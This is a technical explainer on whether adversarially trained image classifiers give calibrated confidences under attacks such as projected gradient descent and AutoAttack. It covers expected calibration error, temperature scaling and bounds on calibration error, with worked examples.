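# Calibration of adversarially robust classifiers under projected gradient descent attacks

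## Classifiers, confidence and adversarial inputs

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and picks one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which also output a probability that the label is right. A classifier is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. It is adversarially robust if an attacker can't change the label by altering the input very slightly. Engineers make networks more robust through adversarial training, which means training them on inputs that an attack has already altered. The usual attack for both training and testing is projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches in many small steps for an alteration that causes an error. Published results conflict on whether networks that resist PGD also give reliable probabilities.

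Most of the experiments use three public image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, sorted into 10 and 100 classes. ImageNet is much larger, with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

### From logits to confidence

The last layer of the network produces one real number for each class, its logit. Logits can have any size and either sign, so the network converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

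$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose a photograph yields the logits 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 23.80, gives probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, here cat, and the confidence is that probability, 84.4%.

The softmax calculation doesn't guarantee that predictions made with 84.4% confidence are correct 84.4% of the time. Softmax outputs are positive and sum to one, so they look like probabilities. Doubling all the network's logits would leave the prediction as cat but raise the confidence to 98%.

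### What calibration means and how to measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition that most later work uses. Write $Y$ for the true class, $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p\right) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

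Calibration is defined over the whole distribution of inputs and labels, so it is a property of a classifier on a population of inputs, not of a single prediction. It also differs from accuracy. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" with 10% confidence is perfectly calibrated on a test set with equal classes, but it is no more accurate than random guessing.

With finitely many test images, hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence, so nobody can check the definition directly. The workaround is to sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of correct answers. Here are ten invented predictions in two bins of equal width:

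| Bin | Confidences | Correct | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.45 | 2 of 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.92, 0.95, 0.98 | 4 of 6 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one bar or point per bin. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. In the example, the left point is above the diagonal, so the classifier is underconfident in that bin (its confidence is lower than its accuracy), while the right point is well below it, so the classifier is overconfident there. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few images.

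The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It averages the gaps and weights each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For the ten predictions, this gives $0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.6 \times 0.233 = 0.18$. The result depends on the binning. If all ten predictions were in one bin, the average confidence would be 0.70 and the accuracy 0.60, and the ECE would drop to 0.10 because the underconfident predictions would offset the overconfident ones. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. Others use bins that each hold the same number of predictions, a variant that Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) call AdaECE in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*. ECE values from different binning schemes are not strictly comparable.

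Two other scores do not use bins, and both reflect accuracy as well as calibration. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the vector of predicted probabilities and a vector with a one at the true class and zeros elsewhere. Log loss, also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. Log loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. For the photograph above, it is 0.17 if the animal is a cat and 2.17 if it is a dog.

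### Miscalibration in deep networks, and temperature scaling

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that the neural networks of the time usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that deeper networks were no longer well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, they compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet. The ResNet was more accurate but overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet. A 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet had an ECE of 5.5%.

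Guo and colleagues' explanation starts from the training objective, which is to minimise log loss. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower the loss by pushing its confidence towards 100%. During part of one CIFAR-100 run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those same images rose, so the network's classifications improved as its probabilities got worse. Greater depth, greater width, batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training) and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights) were all associated with worse calibration, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causation. Their figures describe the networks of 2017 and are little guide to how far off a current model would be.

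They recommended temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the logits 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "cat" falls from 84.4% to 62.9%. With $T = 0.5$, it rises to 98%. Dividing by a positive number and applying the softmax both preserve the order of the classes, so the predicted class stays the same and accuracy cannot change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear transformation of the logits guarantees this. They trace the idea to Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test the calibration of two-class forecasts.

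To choose $T$, an engineer takes labelled examples that the network did not train on and picks the value that minimises log loss on them. The problem has one unknown and is convex in $1/T$, so any reasonable optimiser solves it quickly. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the network classifies every held-out example correctly, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, which pushes the network's confidence towards 100%. This can happen when the held-out set is too small.

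Despite its simplicity, temperature scaling cut the CIFAR-100 ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% and the ImageNet ResNet's from 5.5% to 1.9%. But a single temperature moves all confidences in the same direction. In the ten-prediction example, a higher temperature would shrink the gap in the upper bin and widen the one in the lower bin. The method also assumes that the held-out examples and the later inputs come from the same distribution, an assumption an attacker has a strong incentive to violate.

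### Adversarial inputs

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images they had altered imperceptibly to make a network misclassify them. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. When they added so much random noise to the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset that people could hardly read them, a network still classified about half correctly. Adversarial changes with roughly a sixteenth of that standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero.

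Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) define an adversarial perturbation in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models. For an input $x$ with true class $y$, it is a vector $\delta$, drawn from a set of allowed changes, for which the predicted class of $x + \delta$ differs from $y$. Researchers usually define the allowed set by limiting the vector's norm, a measure of its size: $\|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon$. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget.

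Most of the literature uses one of two norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. Digital images commonly store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which programs rescale to run from 0 to 1, so the smallest possible step is 1/255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value independently by up to eight steps, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the attacker can spread the change across many values or concentrate it in a few. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3 steps to all of them or half the full range to just one.

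Croce and colleagues fix the budgets at 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) and 0.5 ($\ell_2$) for both CIFAR collections, and at 4/255 ($\ell_\infty$) for ImageNet. Such values are meant to ensure that no permitted change alters the true label. If a changed image of a cat no longer showed a cat, the network's new answer would not be an error.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed linearity as the reason changes this small can have an effect. Suppose a linear unit has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$. An attacker who shifts every input by $\varepsilon$, each in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the output by $\varepsilon m n$. This effect grows with $n$, even though no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the output moves by almost 1, compared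 with the gap of 2 between cat and dog in the earlier example. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work, and a single-step attack based on this reasoning fooled the networks they tested.

How precisely an attacker can craft an adversarial input depends on what the attacker knows about the system. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. This knowledge lets the attacker compute the gradient of the loss, which is how the loss changes with each pixel. White-box access is a strong assumption that researchers make to find the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send queries and read the answers. Some black-box attackers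 build a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting inputs against the real system, which often works because different networks tend to misclassify the same adversarial inputs. Others estimate the gradient from the confidence scores that the system returns.

### Where the two properties meet

A classifier can misclassify an adversarial input with high confidence. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network on MNIST with a budget of 0.25, it misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. That budget is large by the standards above, but the digits remain readable because they are nearly black and white.

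The harm from an attack depends on how the classifier's output is used. Suppose a hospital lets a classifier decide alone whenever its confidence exceeds 90% and passes the remaining scans to a doctor. An attack that produces a wrong diagnosis at 60% confidence takes up some of the doctor's time, but if the confidence is 97%, no one checks the diagnosis. Emde and colleagues make a similar point about lending, where a bank that prices loans by the model's confidence will underestimate its risk if that confidence is too high.

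People are a weak safeguard against overconfident classifiers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 participants to say which city a photograph showed, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI displayed an average confidence of 70% to one group and 80% to another. Participants followed wrong advice in 28% of cases in the 70% group and 41% in the 80% group, and only about a quarter of the 80% group noticed that the AI was overconfident. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers told participants about the overconfidence and gave them feedback on each answer. Most then recognised it, but they also began to reject good advice, and their results did not significantly improve. Neither experiment involved an attacker, and the displayed confidence exceeded the AI's accuracy by only ten percentage points.

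There is also some evidence that poor calibration and adversarial vulnerability occur in the same inputs. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained without adversarial training. For each test image, they measured the smallest $\ell_2$ change that would flip the prediction. They sorted the images into ten equal groups by that distance and computed each group's ECE on the unaltered images. The images that were easiest to attack generally had the worst calibration, while the ECE was close to zero for the hardest to attack. ImageNet was a partial exception, since its most fragile images were fairly well calibrated. The proposed explanation is that an easily attacked image lies near the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted class changes. A classifier should be unsure there,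 but an overconfident network is not. Because this is a correlation in undefended networks, it doesn't show whether training that pushes the boundary away from the data also corrects the confidence.

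## Projected gradient descent as the reference attack

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) describes projected gradient descent (PGD) as the most widely used white-box attack on image classifiers. The attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. PGD is meant to change the predicted label, but its design also affects how confident the classifier is in the resulting errors.

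### The update rule

Let $x$ be an image with true class $y$, and let $L$ be the log loss of the network on that class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of the attack under the $\ell_\infty$ norm essentially as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

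where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection onto the allowed set. A full attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker adds random noise to $x$, within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, to get the starting point $x^0$.
2. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.
3. Every colour value moves by $\alpha$, upwards if its gradient is positive and downwards if it is negative. The size of the gradient plays no part.
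4. The projection pulls any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit. It also keeps every value between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. For a stronger attack, the attacker restarts from new random points and counts a success if any run causes an error.

For example, a pixel might have a red value of 120, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, all on the scale from 0 to 255. If the random start is 123 and the gradient stays positive, the value moves to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection reduces to 128. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens the whole perturbation when it exceeds the budget. The method is called "descent" by convention,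 since raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) uses typical training settings: a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and 10 steps. Ten steps can move a pixel value by up to 20/255, and the allowed range is 16/255 wide, so the value can reach either limit from any random start. Researchers usually put the number of steps after the name, as in PGD-10 or PGD-20. Each step needs a forward and backward pass, so adversarial training with PGD-10 takes roughly eleven times as much computation as standard training.

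The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues needs much less computation than PGD because it computes the gradient only once, at the original image, and moves every value by the whole budget in a single step. If the network were linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere and no attack within the budget could do better. In a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, so a direction that raises the loss at the original image may no longer do so a few steps later. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 56.1% of test images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps. Restarts also strengthen the attack. On their MNIST network, accuracy under a 40-step attack fell from 93.2% with one start to 90.4% with 20.

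FGSM is also risky to train on. Mądry and colleagues found that with large budgets, a network could overfit to the narrow set of perturbations FGSM produces and have no robustness to PGD. With small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that the two attacks find similar perturbations.

### A worked example

A linear classifier with two features and two classes is small enough to attack by hand. Define its margin as the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other class, and suppose that

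$$m = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + b.$$

With two classes, the softmax gives the true class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$. An input with a margin of $m = 1$ therefore gets the right label with 73% confidence.

The attacker wants to lower the margin, so $x_1$ must go down and $x_2$ must go up. A step of 0.1 on each feature lowers the margin by $0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$. Suppose the budget is 0.5 per feature and the attack starts from the original input, without random noise:

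| Steps | Margin | Log loss | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.31 | right | 73% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.47 | right | 62% |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.69 | tie | 50% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.97 | wrong | 62% |
| 4 | −1.0 | 1.31 | wrong | 73% |
| 5 | −1.5 | 1.70 | wrong | 82% |

A sixth step would exceed the budget, so the projection would undo it. The loss rises at every step, before and after the label flips, so an attack that maximises the loss continues until it has used the whole budget. The classifier's confidence in its predicted class falls to 50%, then rises again once that class is the wrong one.

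An attacker who only wanted a wrong label could have stopped after the third step, when the classifier had 62% confidence in the error. With steps of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the first error would come at step 21, with 51% confidence. Across the three cases, confidence in the error ranges from 51% to 82%, although the classifier, input and budget are the same.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues derived both the attack and the defence from a single formula. Standard training looks for the network weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss on the training data. They proposed to minimise the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

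$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the engineer's. In practice, the engineer runs PGD on each image in a batch to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the weights by training on the altered images.

This update may not lower the min-max objective, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that, for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the outer objective. Neither condition holds here, because common network layers are not continuously differentiable and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, in which the loss on attacked training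 images fell steadily.

If the objective is close to zero, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on typical data. This guarantee requires finding the true inner maximum, but the loss of a deep network can have many local maxima where a gradient method gets stuck. To see how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues attacked individual test images from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended at many different maxima, about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, but the loss at those maxima was nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD, which would make PGD the strongest "first-order" attack. They noted that isolated maxima with much higher loss could still exist where gradient methods rarely find them.

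The resulting networks were a large advance in 2017. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the best one kept 45.8% accuracy under the strongest attack tested. Training against PGD lowered its accuracy on unaltered images to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after standard training. Network size also mattered, since some small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image.

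### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. One successful perturbation proves that the classifier is not robust on that input, but a failed attack does not prove that it is robust, because the attack may have missed a perturbation that works. Accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound. Computing the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues point out, so researchers have to use bounds for large networks.

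Weak attacks have led researchers to overestimate robustness many times. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers had quickly refuted most papers proposing defences, and published guidelines for testing defences. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that researchers mostly neglected these guidelines because they are hard to apply, and that thirteen later defences still had inflated robustness figures.

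One remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) demonstrates the method on thirteen defences. The attacker studies the defence's paper and source code for a possible weakness, writes a loss function on which gradient descent could succeed, runs the attack, and revises the loss based on the result. This takes skill and time, and a defence that withstands the attack may still not be robust.

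*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a check on the attack. The tester modifies the defended network so that it is guaranteed to have adversarial examples, then runs the original attack on the modified version. If the attack finds none, its failure on the original network is weak evidence that the network is robust.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that needed no tuning. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, they traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy loss (also called log loss).

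Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of the attack that sets its step size automatically. It starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set intervals, it halves the step size and resumes from the point with the highest loss so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the highest loss has stopped improving.

Cross-entropy is a flawed attack objective because the input with the highest loss may still be classified correctly. Suppose one perturbation gives the true class 40% and two other classes 30% each, while another gives the true class 45% and a single other class 55%. The first has the higher loss (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second causes an error. Gradient masking can also make the cross-entropy gradient useless even when adversarial inputs exist. Croce and Hein therefore added the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that is based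 on the margin between logits and does not depend on their scale.

The loss mattered more than the step size. Croce and Hein attacked 43 networks that other researchers had trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. The most successful version of fixed-step PGD on cross-entropy left them with an average accuracy of 54.8%. APGD lowered this to 54.0% with the same loss and to 48.5% with DLR. Even if Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about first-order attacks holds for the maxima of a given loss, a gradient attack on a different loss can find many more errors.

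AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence. The first is APGD on the cross-entropy loss. The second is APGD on a targeted version of the DLR loss, against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, uses gradients to search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

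*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it. The $\ell_\infty$ version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes whose colour values are shifted up or down by the full budget. It then picks a random square, sets a new random shift for each colour within it, and queries the classifier for its scores. It keeps the change if the margin of the true class has shrunk and discards the change otherwise. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

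Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components and measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, with a drop of more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. Adversarial training held up much better than many other defenses. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' public CIFAR-10 network fell by only three points, from 47.0% to 44.0%.

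RobustBench, the public ranking of Croce and colleagues, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. RobustBench excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, those with random components, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because these designs often hinder attacks without making the classifier more robust. Even with these exclusions, AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. One network had 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but this fell to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one. They regard it as a warning sign when a black-box attack beats the white-box ones, as it did here. They also invite outside researchers to submit stronger attacks.

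Scores have risen since the ranking began. An early edition of the RobustBench site put a network from October 2020 first on CIFAR-10, with 65.9% robust accuracy at 8/255. By July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 networks on that list, dating from 2018 to 2024. The best of them, MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, reaches 75.3% robust accuracy and 93.6% on unaltered images. The average robust accuracy is 53.4% on this list, 32.1% on the CIFAR-100 list and 46.7% on the ImageNet list, which uses half the budget. Bunzel also compared 96 of the CIFAR-10 networks with networks of the same or a similar architecture after standard training, and found the robust networks on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images.

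AutoAttack has not displaced PGD, which remains common in recent work:

- For evaluation, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports accuracy under FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and a 30-step attack on a margin loss, alongside AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses both kinds of APGD and Square Attack, and omits FAB as too weak to matter for the networks it tests.
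- For large surveys, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scored 326 ImageNet classifiers by their accuracy under FGSM and PGD relative to their accuracy on unaltered images. A comparison with AutoAttack led them to very similar conclusions.
- For training, PGD-10 is still a standard baseline. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares it on CIFAR-100 with N-FGSM, a single-step method. At a budget of 8/255, the two give similar accuracy under AutoAttack, 23.8% for PGD-10 and 22.7% for N-FGSM. At 32/255, PGD-10 keeps 4.1% and N-FGSM nothing.

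### How the attack determines the confidence of errors

An attack's behavior after it flips a label greatly affects measured calibration, though not the number of labels flipped, and the common attacks differ in this behavior. PGD runs for its full number of steps and tends to produce confident errors. APGD also runs for all its steps and keeps the point with the highest loss. Square Attack stops as soon as the label changes, though its last move may carry the image some way past the decision boundary. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so it returns points on or very near the boundary. For this reason, Croce and Hein did not use FAB on classifiers with random components, where a tiny variation in the output could restore the correct label.

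On the decision boundary, the two leading classes have equal probability, so neither can exceed 50%. An attack that stops there produces low confidence in the wrong label even if the classifier is badly overconfident elsewhere. In the linear example, doubling both logits raises the confidence after five steps of PGD from 82% to 95%. With an attack that takes steps of 0.01 and stops at the first error, the confidence rises only from 51% to 52%.

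AutoAttack runs each of its four attacks only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break, so its perturbed images can come from a mixture of attacks, in proportions that vary by network. In Croce and Hein's results, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by 43.1 points, and APGD on cross-entropy alone accounted for 42.4 of them. For another CIFAR-10 network in the same evaluation, the cross-entropy attack accounted for only 1.6 of the 41.1 points lost. The adversarial images for the two networks come from attacks with different objectives, so a comparison of the networks' average confidence on them would partly reflect that difference.

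The same problem affects comparisons between attacks. Grabinski and colleagues measured the confidence of 71 adversarially trained networks and their conventionally trained counterparts under PGD and Square Attack. Under PGD, the conventionally trained CIFAR networks were typically more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Grabinski and colleagues treat Square Attack as a test of robustness to an attack not used in training. But Square Attack stops once the predicted class changes, while PGD does not, so a difference in confidence between the two attacks may not be due to unfamiliarity.

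A calibration result under attack is hard to interpret without knowing the attack's loss, perturbation budget, step size, number of steps and stopping rule. Even with these details, the result applies only to an attacker who wants to change the label, and some attackers may prefer to change the confidence without changing the label.

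## What calibration error measures after misclassification

In ordinary testing, the tester fixes the population of inputs before looking at any classifier. An attack reverses the order, because the attacker starts from the trained network and uses its gradients to produce a new set of images. If $f$ is the network, $A$ the attack and $\varepsilon$ the budget, calibration under attack compares confidence with accuracy on the pairs

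$$\bigl(A_\varepsilon(x, y; f),\; y\bigr)$$

where $x$ is a test image and $y$ its true class. The altered image depends on $f$, so two networks tested with the same attack on the same test set still receive different images. If an engineer changes the network, even just by choosing a new temperature, the attacker can run the attack again and may arrive at other images. A temperature that gave good calibration on the first set may not do so on the second.

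An expected calibration error (ECE) measured this way applies to one attack and one perturbation budget. It is a lower bound on the ECE an attacker could cause within that budget, because the attack produces one perturbation per image and other permitted perturbations might give a higher ECE. Guarantees that cover every permitted perturbation need different methods.

### Which images to count

Expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on the share of test images that are attacked. Suppose a network is right on 95% of unaltered images and always has 95% confidence, so its ECE is zero. Now suppose an attack makes the network wrong on every image it alters but leaves the confidence at 95%. If the attacker alters every image, the ECE is 0.95. If the attacker alters only one image in ten, overall accuracy falls to 85.5% and the ECE is 0.095. Most studies alter every test image, so their figures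 describe a system that receives only adversarial inputs.

Some testers compute calibration error only on the images that the attack caused the classifier to misclassify. Accuracy on those images is zero by construction, so a calibrated classifier would need zero confidence on all of them. This is impossible for a softmax classifier. With ten classes, its largest probability is at least 10%, so its ECE on these images is at least 0.10. The ECE can still show how confident the errors are, but it doesn't measure whether confidence matches accuracy.

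### Limits on the expected calibration error

Three averages bound the ECE above and below. Let $a$ be the accuracy on the attacked images, $o$ the mean confidence on wrong predictions, and $u$ one minus the mean confidence on correct ones. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, call $o$ overconfidence and $u$ underconfidence. In a reliability diagram, the same words describe confidence above or below accuracy.

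Wenger and colleagues illustrate the difference with inputs so ambiguous that the most likely class is correct only 75% of the time. A classifier that always picks this class with 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it has $o = 0.75$ and $u = 0.25$. Raising its confidence to 90% would improve $u$ to 0.10 but worsen $o$ to 0.90. On such data, a classifier that picks the most likely class can lower one of these values only by raising the other.

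To derive the interval, write $z_i$ for the confidence of prediction $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The formula for the binned ECE then simplifies to

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\;\Bigl|\sum_{i \in B_m} (z_i - c_i)\Bigr|.$$

A wrong prediction contributes a positive difference, $z_i$, and a correct one contributes a negative difference, $-(1 - z_i)$. Within a bin, the two kinds offset each other. Over all $n$ predictions, the positive differences average $(1-a)\,o$ and the negative ones average $-au$. If every prediction falls into the same bin, as much as possible cancels, and the ECE is the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy. If every bin holds only correct or only wrong predictions, nothing cancels. Any other binning gives a value in between:

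$$\bigl|(1-a)\,o - a\,u\bigr| \;\le\; \text{ECE} \;\le\; (1-a)\,o + a\,u$$

Wenger and colleagues proved the lower bound for the exact ECE, which uses no bins. The upper bound follows from the triangle inequality and equals the mean absolute difference between confidence and correctness. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) lists this difference among 82 calibration metrics and cites another researcher's advice not to report it.

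When the attack succeeds on every image, $a = 0$ and both bounds equal $o$, so the ECE is the mean confidence. For the input in the previous section, the linear classifier assigned 51% confidence to the wrong class when the attack stopped just past the decision boundary, and 82% when PGD used the whole budget. If every test input behaved like that one, the classifier's ECE would be 0.51 under the first attack and 0.82 under the second.

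At the other extreme, with no errors, the ECE equals $u$. Emde and colleagues use the two extremes to show that ECE and accuracy can vary independently. A classifier with 50% confidence in every prediction has an ECE of 0.5 whether its predictions are all correct or all wrong. An attack that flipped every predicted label without changing the confidence would therefore reduce its accuracy from 100% to zero and leave its ECE unchanged.

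The distance between the bounds is twice the smaller of $(1-a)\,o$ and $au$, so it can't exceed $2a$. At 5% robust accuracy, the ECE can vary by at most 0.10 for given $o$ and $u$. The upper bound can also be used to check published figures. A network with 95% accuracy and 99% mean confidence on its correct predictions can't have an ECE above 0.06, regardless of how the predictions are binned.

Grabinski and colleagues warn that the ECE is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%. They reason that a network that is mostly wrong, and less confident in its few correct predictions than in its errors, can have a fairly low ECE. The bounds show that this can happen, although 50% accuracy is not a special threshold. For example, a classifier might be right on 30% of attacked images, with 31% confidence each time, and wrong on the rest with 39% confidence. Its confidence is misleading because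 it is always higher on the errors. With ten bins of equal width, all the predictions share a bin and the ECE is 0.07. With fifteen bins, a bin edge at one third separates the correct predictions from the wrong ones, and the ECE is 0.48. These two values are the lower and upper bounds.

Real confidences are more spread out than in this example, so a change of bins rarely has such a large effect. But the example suggests being careful when a robust network keeps about half its accuracy, because both terms in the bounds can then be large, and the ECE depends heavily on whether right and wrong predictions share bins. The binning hardly matters if an attack makes the network misclassify nearly every image.

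### Three classifiers on the same test set

Suppose a tester attacks three classifiers on 1,000 images from ten equally common classes:

- Classifier A is wrong on every image, with 95% confidence.
- Classifier B is right on 500 images with 70% confidence and wrong on the other 500 with 40% confidence.
- Classifier C gives every class a probability of 10% on every image, and is right on 100 of them by chance.

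The Brier score and log loss also depend on the probabilities of the other classes. We assume that the true class gets 30% when B is wrong, and that the other classes split the remaining probability equally. AUROC, in the table's last row, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

| Measure | A | B | C |
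|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Mean confidence when right | none right | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Top-label Brier score (lower is better) | 0.90 | 0.125 | 0.09 |
| Full Brier score (lower is better) | 1.89 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 5.19 | 0.78 | 2.30 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | undefined | 1 | 0.5 |

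B is the most useful of the three, because a user who accepted its answers above 50% confidence and sent the rest to a person would accept every correct answer and no wrong one. C has a perfect ECE for the same reason as the earlier classifier that labelled every image "cat" with 10% confidence. C would still score better than B if ECE were measured only on wrong predictions, with 0.10 against B's 0.40.

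*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating uncertainty estimates, warns about such classifiers but adds that very high ECE values do indicate bad uncertainty estimates. A's ECE of 0.95 is therefore evidence that its uncertainty estimates are bad, but C's ECE of zero doesn't show that its estimates are good.

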